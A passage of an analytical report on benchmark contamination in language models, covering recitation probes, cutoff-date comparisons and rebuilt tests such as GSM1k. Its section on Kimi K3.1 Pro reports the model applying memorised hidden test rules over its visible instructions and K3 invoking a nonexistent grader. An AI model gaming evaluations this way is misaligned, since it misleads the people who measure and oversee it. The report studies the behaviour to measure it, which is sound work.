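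Older probes often give a model the first half of a question and ask for the second. A model can sometimes do this without having seen the question, because the first half limits what can follow. The prompt in the new probe contains no part of the item that the model recites.

An item counts as leaked only if the model reproduces, in one generated item, the whole question, the correct answer, and either all of the options or the passage. The team ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but accepted no paraphrases. For programming problems, the model must reproduce the benchmark's own solution, and a different working program doesn't count.

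| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MBPP | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 9.2% |
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| WinoGrande | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

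The strict rule misses many reproduced questions because it also requires a matching solution. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the questions in HumanEval+, which reuses HumanEval's problems but has its own reference solutions. Only 6.1% of the items count as leaked, because the solutions usually differed. The table also understates how much of HumanEval was reproduced by the two models that appear least contaminated. Without the solution requirement, their rates are 22.0% for DeepSeek and 18.9% for Hy3.

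WinoGrande is an exception in the other direction, because its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word and have opposite answers. A model that sees one sentence in its prompt can write the other without having trained on it. All four models match about the same share of its items, and the team does not treat those matches as evidence of leakage. This probe therefore can't show whether WinoGrande leaked, which matters for the index of Ho and colleagues because WinoGrande fixes its scale. DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, may have a milder form of the same problem. All four models match between 1.9% and 3.3% of its items, and ERNIE matches the fewest.

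#### What a recited item proves

A model that reproduces a long test item exactly, including its answer and typing errors, almost certainly trained on that item. The order of the items is further evidence. A model that reproduces HumanEval's problems in sequence probably trained on the test file or a close copy of it, because blog posts and forum threads would not keep the problems in order.

This may explain why HumanEval is rare in web crawls but common in model output. The file could have come from a code repository or a collection of datasets. If so, exposure to HumanEval depends more on which files a developer includes than on how long the test has been on the web. Exact search may also have missed some copies, since even a small change in a program's text prevents a match.

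A test file can enter training data by accident, as GPQA did with Soofi S, so a model's recitation of test items doesn't show that anyone leaked the test on purpose.

#### What silence leaves open

The team warns that finding no matches does not prove that a model's training data was clean. Models mostly recite text word for word only when they have trained on it many times, and a few copies of a test item could raise a score even if the model can't recite it. Xu and colleagues found between 10.8% and 30.2% of OpenBookQA's questions in each of the four corpora, but three of the four base models recited no complete item from it. Those models probably trained on some of the test, unless their developers filtered it out.

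The probe also misses reworded copies, including the kind of soft contamination that researchers have found in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. The measured rate also depends on the length of the output. The team allowed 256 tokens after each MMLU question and 4,096 after each GPQA question, so a low rate on MMLU is weaker evidence that the test is absent from the training data than the same rate on GPQA. It is therefore safer to compare models on the same test than to compare rates across tests.

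The probe also needs a base model, and the companies with the strongest models rarely release one. Researchers must then question the finished model, as OpenAI did in its probe of SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. Further training may make a model less likely to reproduce a test without removing the advantage it gained from seeing it. A finished model's failure to reproduce a test is therefore probably even weaker evidence that the test was not in its training data.

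### How much of a score comes from recall

To estimate how much each model depends on leaked items, the team calculated an "Anti-Hack score". They took the results of an ordinary test run and marked every recited item wrong, keeping the total number of items the same.

| Average over 20 benchmarks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
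| Ordinary score | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Anti-Hack score, strict rule | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |
| Anti-Hack score, question alone | 74.45 | 76.41 | 71.06 | 60.93 |

Under the strict rule, the losses range from 1.3 points for Hy3 to 16.6 for ERNIE, which drops from first place to last. MiMo drops from second to third. The smallest losses are partly an artefact of WinoGrande, whose paired sentences lower every model's average by about half a point. That is more than a third of what DeepSeek and Hy3 lose.

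The Anti-Hack score assumes that the model would have failed every item it can recite, so it is useful as a warning but not as an estimate of how well the model would have done without the leak. On OpenBookQA, this assumption cuts ERNIE's score from 98.6% to 14.2%. DeepSeek scored 95.8% on the same test without reciting any of it, so ERNIE would surely have scored far above 14.2% if it had never trained on OpenBookQA.

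The same tables allow a fairer estimate, by comparing a model's accuracy on the items it recited with its accuracy on the rest. On GPQA, ERNIE answered 118 of the 155 recited questions correctly (76%), but only 147 of the other 293 (50%). The other three models scored between 48% and 51% on the whole test. If ERNIE would have scored close to 50% without the leak, its reported 59% is about nine points too high. In the equation with an exposure term, with α = 1, this difference corresponds to an E of about 0.36, close to the 0.4 in the invented example.

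The gap is smaller on GSM8K, where ERNIE got about 92% of the recited problems right and 86% of the rest. This suggests that the leak added around five points to its score, whereas the Anti-Hack calculation subtracts 74 points.

Excluding the recited items, instead of marking them wrong, would give ERNIE an average of roughly 84 over the 20 benchmarks and keep it in first place. The reversed ranking therefore depends on the assumption that recited items deserve no credit.

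This calculation could err in either direction. ERNIE probably trained on some of the items it didn't recite, which would make the comparison too favorable to it. The clearest case is HumanEval, where ERNIE solved all six of the problems it didn't recite. But the recited GPQA questions may have been easier than the rest. The other models' scores on the same two groups of questions would show whether they were, but the published tables give only totals. Without any leak, ERNIE's average would probably be between 68.55 and 84, and likely closer to 84, because models with few leaked items do well on most of the same tests.

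### Whether leakage is accelerating

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* claims that leakage is getting worse, and its abstract dates the worsening to a single month. The evidence for this trend in base models is thin, because the paper covers only one model from each of four companies (Baidu, DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi). Baidu's ERNIE, a recent release, leaks the most, but that may be because it is newer or because Baidu prepared its data differently. Separating the two explanations would require older and newer base models from the same company, and preferably from several.

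The data does show large differences between developers. HumanEval had been on the web for four or five years when these models came out, yet the share of it they reproduce ranges from 6.7% to 96.3%, so time online evidently didn't determine how much of the test each model learned. Xiaomi's MiMo reproduces most of HumanEval but no complete items from OpenBookQA or GPQA, which looks more like the result of particular files entering the training data than of a general build-up of test items. Developers can also filter a test out of the data, as the K2 Team did with GSM8K.

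If leaks depend mainly on the developer, they will scatter the points around a trend line more than they change its slope. A line drawn only through record-setting models, like that of Ho and colleagues, is more vulnerable because a leaked test makes a model more likely to set a record. ERNIE, for example, had the highest ordinary average of these four models. Models with leaks will therefore be overrepresented on such a line, but the line would be steeper only if leakage grew over time.

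### Hidden test rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Two models from the same company, Moonshot AI, provide better evidence on the role of time. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by British and American government institutes, gives Kimi K3's release date as July 16, 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in late October. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes it as a post-trained version of K3, where post-training is everything a developer does after the base model is finished. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, adds that it uses the same base and received substantially more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Any difference in what the two models remember of a test should therefore come from post-training.

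Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives AI agents practical tasks to carry out on a computer's command line, then runs tests to check the results. The agent can't see these tests while it works, but the benchmark's makers host the dataset online, so the tests could end up in training data.

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker reported on November 3, 2026 that K3.1 Pro referred to rules that exist only in the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts. K3 did so in none. When they edited task files so that the visible text contradicted such a rule, K3.1 Pro kept applying the hidden rule.

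The benchleaking team repeated the comparison with one attempt per task. When the models solved 63 tasks normally, K3.1 Pro produced apparent hidden rules on nine (14.3%) and K3 on one (1.6%). In another version, the team wrote the opening of the model's reasoning so that the model continued by listing the instructions it had supposedly received. Out of 66 tasks, K3.1 Pro listed at least one hidden rule on 34 (51.5%) and K3 on six (9.1%).

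One of those tasks is to write a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and its instructions don't specify how high or low each voice may go. K3.1 Pro listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. In a task on radioactivity in food, K3.1 Pro considered an extra calculation step but left it out, despite having a physical reason to think it might be needed. It cited an instruction that the task doesn't contain, and its answer fell within the range that the hidden test accepts.

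Some of these cases could be good guesses. Choral singers have conventional ranges, and a model with knowledge of music might supply them without being given them, especially when the prompt pushes it to list instructions. The automatic judge that counted the cases may also have made mistakes. But guesses and judging errors should affect both models, so K3's results give a rough idea of how often they happen, and K3.1 Pro's rates are several times higher. Guessing is an even less likely explanation for the edited task files, because a model inferring sensible rules should have followed the new text.

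Memorisation of the actual tests is the most likely explanation, though training on the test task may have contributed. A model that practises on thousands of tasks with hidden checks could learn what such checks usually require. The older model, K3, already showed signs of this. In July, LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reported that in 2,544 runs on biology tasks, K3 kept referring to a "grader" even when none existed. K3 is therefore not a clean baseline for training aimed at tests in general, even if it had memorised few of Terminal-Bench's rules.

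Exposure rose in about three months between an older and a newer model from the same developer, built on the same base model. One pair of models from one company is not enough to tell how often other developers' models change in the same way.

The effect on K3.1 Pro's score is also uncertain. Recall on the nine tasks in the normal runs added at most 14 percentage points, and that assumes the model would have failed all nine without the remembered rule. The model may also have used other remembered rules without mentioning them, which a search of its written reasoning would miss. The same team found that K3.1 Pro scored 15.8 points lower on MaxxBench's altered versions of familiar coding tasks than on the originals. However, the drop was almost as large for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for which the team reports no such recall.

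## Comparisons of items published before and after a model's training cutoff

Researchers can also look for exposure using only scores and dates, so they can test closed models too. They give one model a long series of similar items with known publication dates and check whether accuracy falls at the model's training cutoff. The model may have trained on the older items but not on the newer ones. Its ability C is the same for all items, so in the equation with an exposure term, the log-odds of success are α(C − D + E) on older items and α(C − D) on newer ones. If both groups are equally difficult, the log-odds differ by αE, the effect of exposure.

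The items have to come from a source that keeps publishing, such as a programming contest, because a test released all at once falls entirely on one side of any cutoff.

### Early studies

In March 2023, Horace He reported an informal check in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on Codeforces, a programming contest site, and none of ten recent ones. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) built on this check by testing GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both with a training cutoff of September 2021, on 8,116 Codeforces problems. It also tested them on 837 problems from Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles, where the models had to give the final answer without writing a program.

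They also counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. If the models had trained on copies of the problems, they should do better on those that appeared more often, but only among problems published before the cutoff. They used regression to estimate this effect separately for problems published before and after the cutoff, controlling for each problem's difficulty rating on the site that published it. The table shows the factor by which the odds of success change for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of GitHub mentions.

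| | GPT-4, before cutoff | GPT-4, after | GPT-3.5-Turbo, before | GPT-3.5-Turbo, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces | 1.045 | 1.000 | 1.025 | 1.014 |
| Project Euler | 1.478 | none solved | 1.277 | none solved |

Multiplying the odds of success by 1.045 would raise a 50% chance to 51.1%, and multiplying them by 1.478 would raise it to 59.6%. On Codeforces, GPT-4's interval after the cutoff (0.986 to 1.014) excludes the value from before the cutoff, so the effect seems to disappear. This is better evidence of contamination than a fall in accuracy alone. If popular problems are easier in ways the ratings don't capture, that should help a model on both sides of the cutoff.

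The Project Euler result is weaker. Neither model solved any of the newer problems, so the regression can't estimate an effect of popularity on them, and the effect for GPT-3.5-Turbo on the older problems was not statistically significant. The Codeforces intervals are probably too narrow, because the regression counts every test case as a separate trial, although a program that passes one test case is likely to pass the others. Two direct tests of memory also didn't fit the pattern. The models were no better at recalling the titles of much-copied problems, and they were worse at recalling their topic tags.

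Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, compared whole datasets instead of items from one series. They tested 12 models on 16 classification datasets. The dataset was older than the model's training data in 136 of the model-dataset pairs and newer in the other 56. Models beat a baseline that always gives the most common label significantly more often on the older datasets. On datasets they could not have trained on, they rarely beat it by a statistically significant margin.

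Datasets can differ in difficulty, so Li and Flanigan removed tasks known to be hard for language models, including GSM8K. Among the rest, release year explained almost none of the variation in the accuracy of models trained specifically for each task (R² = 0.001). Still, they describe this kind of analysis as having high recall but low precision, meaning that it will usually catch contamination but will also flag other things. Their definition of task contamination is also closer to training on the test task, because it includes training on other examples of the same task.

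#### Time windows in LiveCodeBench

Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) designed *LiveCodeBench* to compare a model's scores on problems published before and after its training cutoff. They collected 511 problems from programming contests held between May 2023 and May 2024 and recorded each contest's date, so users can score a model on problems from any period they choose. For a model with no published cutoff, they use its release date.

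A model that DeepSeek released in September 2023 had the largest fall in performance. Its base version solved about 60% of the May problems from LeetCode, one of the contest sites, and almost none of the September ones. The monthly figures are rough because there were only about 18 LeetCode problems a month, but the fall is too large to be due to chance. GPT-4o also did worse on LeetCode problems published after its cutoff. Codestral, a coding model from Mistral, solved 36.5% of problems from before February 2024 and 28.3% of later ones.

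GPT-4-Turbo's scores changed little over the same months, so the contests probably didn't just get harder. It is a good comparison because its cutoff, April 2023, came before the first problem. But Claude 3's scores didn't fall sharply either, even though its cutoff, August 2023, was during the period. Scores on AtCoder, which supplied just over half of the problems, were fairly steady for all models. The effect therefore depended on the developer and the website as well as the date.

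Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, ran a more formal test on a later version of LiveCodeBench, which has 1,055 problems. They compared each model with newer models whose cutoffs were in 2025. The newer models' exposure should not change at the earlier model's cutoff, so subtracting their scores removes the effect of changes in problem difficulty. After this subtraction, GPT-4o's advantage on problems published before its cutoff was 9.0 percentage points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 9.5 points. Neither model had a significant jump at any of the five other dates tested. This is the clearest evidence from cutoff comparisons that exposure raised the scores of widely used models.

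### Results from 2026

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,756 medical cases from online communities where verified doctors answer questions. Each case has a list of criteria, based on the doctor's advice, for marking a model's answer. Of 38 models, 32 scored lower on cases published after their training cutoff than on the full set. The largest drop was 3.99 points, for Kimi K2.

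These drops understate the difference between old and new cases, because the full set includes the new ones. If half of the cases came after a model's cutoff, a drop of 3.99 points from the full set would mean that the model scored about 8 points lower on new cases than on old ones. But the count of 32 out of 38 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models answered many of the same recent cases. If those cases happened to be harder, most of the models would score lower on them.

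Yan and colleagues suggest outdated medical knowledge as a second cause. Guidelines change, and a model trained before a change may give advice that used to be correct. To test this, they gave six models the January 2026 cases with and without retrieved medical sources.

| Model | All cases | January 2026 cases | January 2026 cases with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.23 | 36.84 | 37.17 |
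| Grok 4.1 | 28.28 | 24.21 | 27.39 |
| Baichuan M3 | 25.61 | 24.54 | 25.21 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 25.03 | 23.24 | 24.18 |
| GLM-4.5 | 22.46 | 16.19 | 20.45 |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.45 | 8.68 | 15.47 |

Retrieval recovered the whole loss for Qwen3-14B but only about a seventh of it for GPT-5.2. Retrieval might have raised scores on the older cases by just as much, which the table doesn't report, so the recovery doesn't prove that outdated knowledge caused the loss. Yan and colleagues also sorted the leading models' 100 worst answers by type of error. Gaps in knowledge accounted for at most 8% of them, while failure to fit the advice to the patient accounted for 35% to 48%. Exposure, outdated knowledge and harder cases could each explain some of the loss, and the data can't separate their effects.

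In *HouseholdBench*, Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict how American households answered surveys about their spending, work, housing and expectations. They compared the models' performance on answers released up to February 16, 2026 with performance on later answers for the same tasks. Some of the newest models have training cutoffs after that date, so they made a second comparison using 454 answers released from July 2026 onward, after the June cutoff of Claude Fable 5.1. Neither comparison showed a large, systematic change in performance.

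The HouseholdBench paper suggests that training data seldom contains individual households' answers. The prompts also supply the household's history and recent economic figures, so a model doesn't need up-to-date knowledge. HouseholdBench is therefore most useful as a check on the method. It shows that scores need not fall after a cutoff when a model has little to remember and its knowledge is unlikely to become outdated. It provides much less evidence about contamination in public exams or coding tests.

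*InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found no sudden drop in scores, but this result is harder to interpret. The benchmark has 322 programming problems in which the program must make queries to uncover hidden information. For each of six models, Li, Shen and colleagues calculated the average score on all problems from a given year onward, then moved that starting year forward. The averages changed gradually.

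However, averaging all later years can hide a sudden drop. Suppose a model solves 50% of the problems in each of the three years before its cutoff and 30% in the year after, with equal numbers of problems each year. As the starting year moves forward, the average falls from 45% to 43%, 40% and then 30%, so a sudden drop of 20 points looks like a decline that gradually steepens. The analysis also uses the same calendar years for every model instead of splitting the problems at each model's own cutoff, so it is only weak evidence against contamination.

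### How the wording of questions affects the result

How researchers turn a dated source into a question can also affect whether scores fall after the cutoff. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2026) used two kinds of question made from the same mathematics and physics papers, posted between May 2023 and June 2025. For the first kind, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 1,643 multi-step reasoning problems from theorems in the papers. For the second, it removed five meaningful terms from a paper's abstract, and the tested model had to fill in the blanks.

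Eight models scored an average of 2.19 points higher on reasoning problems from after their cutoffs than on those from before (95% interval 0.61 to 3.78). The exceptions were in mathematics, where Llama 3.3 70B's score fell by 5.2 points and o3-mini's by 3.5. Scores also fell on the fill-in-the-blank questions. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the three models that answered both kinds of question.

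| Model | Reasoning problems, mathematics | Reasoning problems, physics | Fill-in-the-blank questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | +1.6 | +3.7 | −0.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.5 | +5.1 | −2.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +4.1 | +2.5 | −1.5 |

The falls in the last column are small. They come from 400 papers with five blanks each, so each difference has a standard error of at least two points, and none of the three falls is clearly distinguishable from chance. Stronger evidence comes from tests of three older models on a second set of mathematics papers, where scores fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points.

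Zhang and colleagues then rewrote questions from tests that did show a fall. They used o4-mini to change the names, setting and values in 400 LiveCodeBench problems without changing the solution method. For instance, a problem about matching parentheses became one about matching square brackets. GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear fall on the rewritten problems.

The effect was less complete for multiple-choice questions about dated events on Wikipedia. Rewriting the question but not the answer options reduced GPT-3.5-Turbo's fall from 2.65 points to 0.62 and turned GPT-4's fall of 1.04 into a gain of 2.81. GPT-4o mini still lost 4.99 points, compared with 7.59 before the rewriting. Some loss is to be expected however the question is worded, because a model's training data doesn't include events after its cutoff.

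#### Tracing answers to training documents

To find out why wording matters, Zhang and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how much a single training document affected a model's answer. The influence of a document z is approximately:

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

θ stands for the model's weights, f is the log-probability of the answer, and L is the model's training loss on the document. The two gradients, marked ∇, give the changes to the weights that would most affect f and L. The matrix G describes how the loss curves around the current weights, and the small constant λ keeps the calculation stable. A document has a large influence if training on it a little more would make the answer noticeably more likely.

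This requires a model with public training data, so they used OLMo 2 7B and 40 papers known to be in that data. For each question, they ranked a sample of 10,000 documents that included those 40 papers. The source paper came first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the reasoning problems. It was in the top three for all of the fill-in-the-blank questions and 25% of the reasoning problems.

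This supports the idea that copied wording helps a model retrieve the text it trained on. But a question that repeats most of an abstract will resemble that abstract in any such calculation, so the copying itself accounts for some of the difference. The analysis also doesn't measure whether the model answered correctly, and 40 papers is a small sample.

The reasoning problems came from papers in the training data but were hard to trace back to them. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that a model may be contaminated even if its scores don't fall after the cutoff. Scores on rewritten questions may hold steady because having seen the source gives the model little help in answering them. If so, the scores are a better measure of ability, even though the model trained on the source.

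### Other causes of a fall

Besides exposure, the simplest explanation for lower scores on newer items is that those items are harder. Difficulty ratings help rule this out only if the raters apply the same standard from year to year. A clean comparison model is better, as GPT-4-Turbo was for LiveCodeBench. Newer items can also be easier. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models scored higher on items published after the cutoff because the growing number of papers includes more trivial results, which make easier questions. The easier questions could have hidden a small effect of exposure.

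Facts also change, and a model has less knowledge of events further from its training data. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on forecasting questions settled at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so none could have trained on the outcomes. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions. In a simple comparison, this difference would look like contamination. Legitimate knowledge of recent events probably matters less for programming problems and theorems, whose answers don't change.

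Scores and dates alone provably can't separate exposure to outcomes from legitimate knowledge, however many questions a model answers. One solution is to use only items close to the cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually while exposure to outcomes stops there. Another is a difference-in-differences comparison with a clean model whose knowledge fades at the same rate. In a comparison of four leading models with nearly clean ones, none of the four had a significant jump at its own cutoff. A separate comparison of GPT-5.5 with archived forecasts by related models did find a jump, but it had only 60 questions from before the cutoff.

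Even a real jump at the cutoff may not equal the benefit of exposure. Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on the same documents, except that one copy's documents stated the outcomes of forecasting questions. That copy's jump was about twice the average benefit per exposed question, partly because most of the stated outcomes were "no", which made the model lean towards "no" on later questions too and do worse on them.

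Misreported cutoffs also distort the comparison. If the true cutoff is later than the stated one, some exposed items end up in the clean group and the score gap shrinks. If the true cutoff is much earlier, the model has had no exposure to items on either side of the stated date. Any fall in scores at that date must then have another cause, but a researcher who trusted the developer would blame contamination. Such errors could easily arise, since Anthropic has published two dates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 that are five months apart.

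### Why exposure may cause no fall

Developers can add newer material after the main phase of training. Roberts and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledged training GPT-4 on a small amount of data from after its cutoff. Li and Flanigan found a possible example in a dataset of statements by the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee. The dataset was published after the GPT-3 models' cutoffs, yet the later GPT-3 models did unusually well on it. Its creators had tested GPT-3 models on the dataset before publishing it, and OpenAI may have used those queries in later training.

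Contamination can also occur without a sharp drop in accuracy at the cutoff. Exposure to an item builds up gradually after publication, so accuracy may decline slowly across items from the years before the cutoff, which looks much like a gradual increase in difficulty. Accuracy may not fall at all if the model has had similar exposure to items on both sides of the cutoff, for example through older versions of the same problems.

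Small samples also make real effects hard to detect. A simple comparison needs about 1,570 items on each side of the cutoff to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 50% to 45%. Jain and colleagues had only 511 LiveCodeBench problems in total. The smallest effects that Zhang and Stadie's comparisons of leading models could reliably detect ranged from 0.05 to 0.11 on their scoring scale, and the largest misleading gap in their first test was 0.061.

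### From one model's gap to a trend line

The gap between a model's scores on items published before and after its training cutoff estimates how much exposure raised its score on the earlier items. Exposure biases the slope of a trend line only if this increase changes from older to newer models on the same test, so even a large drop in scores at every model's cutoff would not show that the slope is wrong.

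The gap matters more when the trend line includes models from before the test was published. GPT-4o's 9-point jump on LiveCodeBench corresponds to an E of about 0.36 if its scores were near 50% and α = 1. Suppose a test came out midway through a six-year trend with evenly spaced models, and every later model gained 0.36 from exposure. A straight line fitted to all the models would then be too steep by 0.09 units a year. That would be about a sixth of the 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues estimated, although a stitched index would dilute the error from a single test.

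This calculation assumes that a jump at the cutoff applies to an entire old test, which may not be true. The jump involves problems only a few months old, and a test that has been online for years has had more time to spread. Zhang and Stadie decline to extend their LiveCodeBench estimates beyond the cutoff because the assumption needed to do so fails for those data.

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo have the same stated cutoff, but a Codeforces problem's popularity on GitHub had a larger effect on GPT-4's results than on GPT-3.5-Turbo's. More capable models may therefore benefit more from exposure to test problems, perhaps because they memorize more of their training data. However, the two models may also have had different training data, and one pair can't establish a trend.

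Li and Flanigan compared two models in the GPT-3 series, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002. The second model's training data extends 20 months further, and its average performance was higher on datasets from before 2021 but lower on newer ones. A trend line based only on the older datasets would have shown progress that was absent on the newer ones. Li and Flanigan attribute this to training that favoured certain older datasets, which could mean training on the test task as well as exposure to actual test items.

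To measure the bias properly, researchers would need to run the same cutoff comparison on many models released over several years, using items of similar age and difficulty. They would have more control if they trained models on data that stops at chosen dates, but this wouldn't show what happened in existing commercial models. Alternatively, researchers could score every model on items newer than the latest cutoff among them, as Jain and colleagues did by using only problems from September 2023 onward. Measuring a long trend this way requires running old models on new items, which isn't always possible. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the LiveCodeBench comparison, they had to leave out Gemini 1.5 and the DeepSeek model with the sharpest fall because the developers had retired them.

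## Comparisons with newly written, altered and private tests

Cutoff comparisons require items published over several years. If a test's items were all published at once, researchers can instead write a new version and give both versions to the same models. The gap in log-odds between the two versions is αE plus any difference in difficulty.

Only growth in the gap between scores on the original and new versions biases a trend line, so the two versions needn't be equally hard. Suppose the new version is harder by 0.3 in log-odds, and the gap is 0.4 for an older model and 0.6 for a newer one. Exposure accounts for 0.1 of the first gap and 0.3 of the second. An analyst can calculate the growth of 0.2 without knowing how much harder the new version is, because the extra difficulty cancels out as long as it affects both models equally.

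### Writing a matched test

The best-known rebuilt test is GSM1k, a set of 1,205 arithmetic word problems that Scale AI commissioned to match GSM8K. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) reports that people wrote the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one requiring a set number of steps. Someone else then solved it without seeing the answer. These and other quality checks cut 2,108 drafts to 1,375, and the team dropped another 170 so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's.

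They checked the match in three ways:

- Nineteen people saw sets of four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem, and picked out the new one 21.8% of the time. Guessing would give 20%.
- Fourteen others solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, so the new test is, if anything, slightly easier.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, did about equally well on both.

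The last check is weaker than it looks because the largest GPT-2 solved fewer than 1% of the problems on either test, and scores that low can't show which test is harder.

Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, set a stricter standard when they rebuilt part of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common false beliefs. They call the new set a retro-holdout, a substitute for the private portion that the test's makers never set aside. They accepted their new questions only after four statistical tests found no significant difference from the originals. Models from before TruthfulQA scored about the same on both sets. A small language model trained to tell the sets apart was right 53.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. People asked to pick the one new question out of three were right 31.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% expected by chance.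 The fourth test compared how similar in meaning the questions within each set were to one another.

The tests can miss a real difference in difficulty. For Davinci-002, one of the three older models, the estimated difference was 3.3 points with an uncertainty of 8.0, so the new questions could be several points harder or easier. The tests can also detect differences unrelated to difficulty. When Haimes and colleagues applied the tests to the 50 GSM1k problems then public, the trained classifier distinguished those problems from GSM8K's slightly better than chance, perhaps just because of their wording.

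Rebuilding TruthfulQA also exposed a different source of bias in trends, which is how the questions were selected. Its makers chose many of them because a version of GPT-3 got them wrong. That version is no longer available, so Haimes and colleagues couldn't repeat the selection and rebuilt only questions that hadn't gone through it. Other GPT-3 models do significantly better on those questions. A trend line that begins with the model used for the selection will therefore start too low and rise too steeply, even if no model has trained on the test.

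### Which models lost points

Zhang, Da and colleagues tested models on both arithmetic sets between April and July 2024. Yi-6B-Chat had the largest drop, from 43.7% on GSM8K to 35.7% on GSM1k. Math-Shepherd, a version of Mistral 7B trained for mathematics, dropped 7.2 points, and Phi-2 and Llama 3 8B Instruct each dropped a little over 6. If α = 1 and the two tests are equally hard, these drops correspond to an E between 0.25 and 0.44.

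The leading models' scores barely dropped on the new test. GPT-4o scored 93.1% on the old test and 92.9% on the new one, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did slightly better on the new one. This is partly because exposure adds fewer points near the ceiling, but an E of 0.4 would still have given GPT-4o a gap of about three points. Zhang, Da and colleagues suggest that leading developers may filter their data more carefully, or that a strong enough model can solve new problems of this kind whether or not it has seen the old ones. They favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model.

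Training on GSM8K's test questions probably explains only some of the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of those questions tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Two versions of Mixtral 8x22B had the lowest and highest probabilities but similar gaps, of 2.0 and 2.6 points. Math-Shepherd had a large gap despite a fairly low probability. Its developers trained it with machine-written data on solution steps, which may have exposed the model to GSM8K's reasoning without its questions. Developers may also have trained on similar problems or chosen between versions of a model by their GSM8K scores.

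On TruthfulQA, by contrast, leading models did lose points. Haimes and colleagues found gaps of up to 16 points among 20 models, including 13.1 for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. GPT-4 had no gap on arithmetic. A plausible explanation is that exposure helps more on tests of knowledge, because a capable model can work out the answer to a new word problem but not a fact it never learned. If so, a gap measured on one benchmark doesn't reliably indicate the bias on another.

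Haimes and colleagues conclude that developers game evaluations, but an accident like the one with Soofi S would have had the same effect.

### Whether the gap is wider for newer models

Neither study analyses its gaps by release date, but the GSM1k results include older and newer Llama models of similar size, and successive Phi models. The table gives the gap in log-odds under the main prompt and under an alternative prompt with different worked examples and a different answer format.

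| Model, oldest first within each family | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap in log-odds | Gap with the alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.1% | 11.6% | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.2% | 44.8% | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Phi-1.5 | 32.4% | 27.4% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Phi-3-mini | 78.8% | 74.8% | 0.22 | 0.04 |

The gap grew from 2.5 percentage points for Llama 2 to 5.4 for Llama 3 but didn't change in log-odds. The newer model scores in the middle of the range, where the same exposure adds more points, so the larger gap in points doesn't by itself indicate growing contamination. The Phi gaps are also nearly constant under the main prompt, and in both families the gap shrinks under the alternative prompt.

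These results show no sign that exposure to GSM8K was growing, but they are too imprecise to rule it out. Each gap has a standard error of about 0.1 units, and growth of only 0.05 units a year would matter for the trend Ho and colleagues estimated. The choice of prompt can also change a gap by more than exposure plausibly could. DeepSeekMath 7B scored 3.1 points higher on the new test than on GSM8K under the main prompt, and 6.4 points lower under the alternative. The main prompt cut its GSM8K score from 76.0% to 18.7%, probably because the scoring software couldn't recognise most of its answers.

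The TruthfulQA gaps don't suggest growth either, since GPT-4's gap is smaller than the older GPT-3.5's. But both studies date from 2024, so they don't include models released since then.

### Comparing one year's contest with the next

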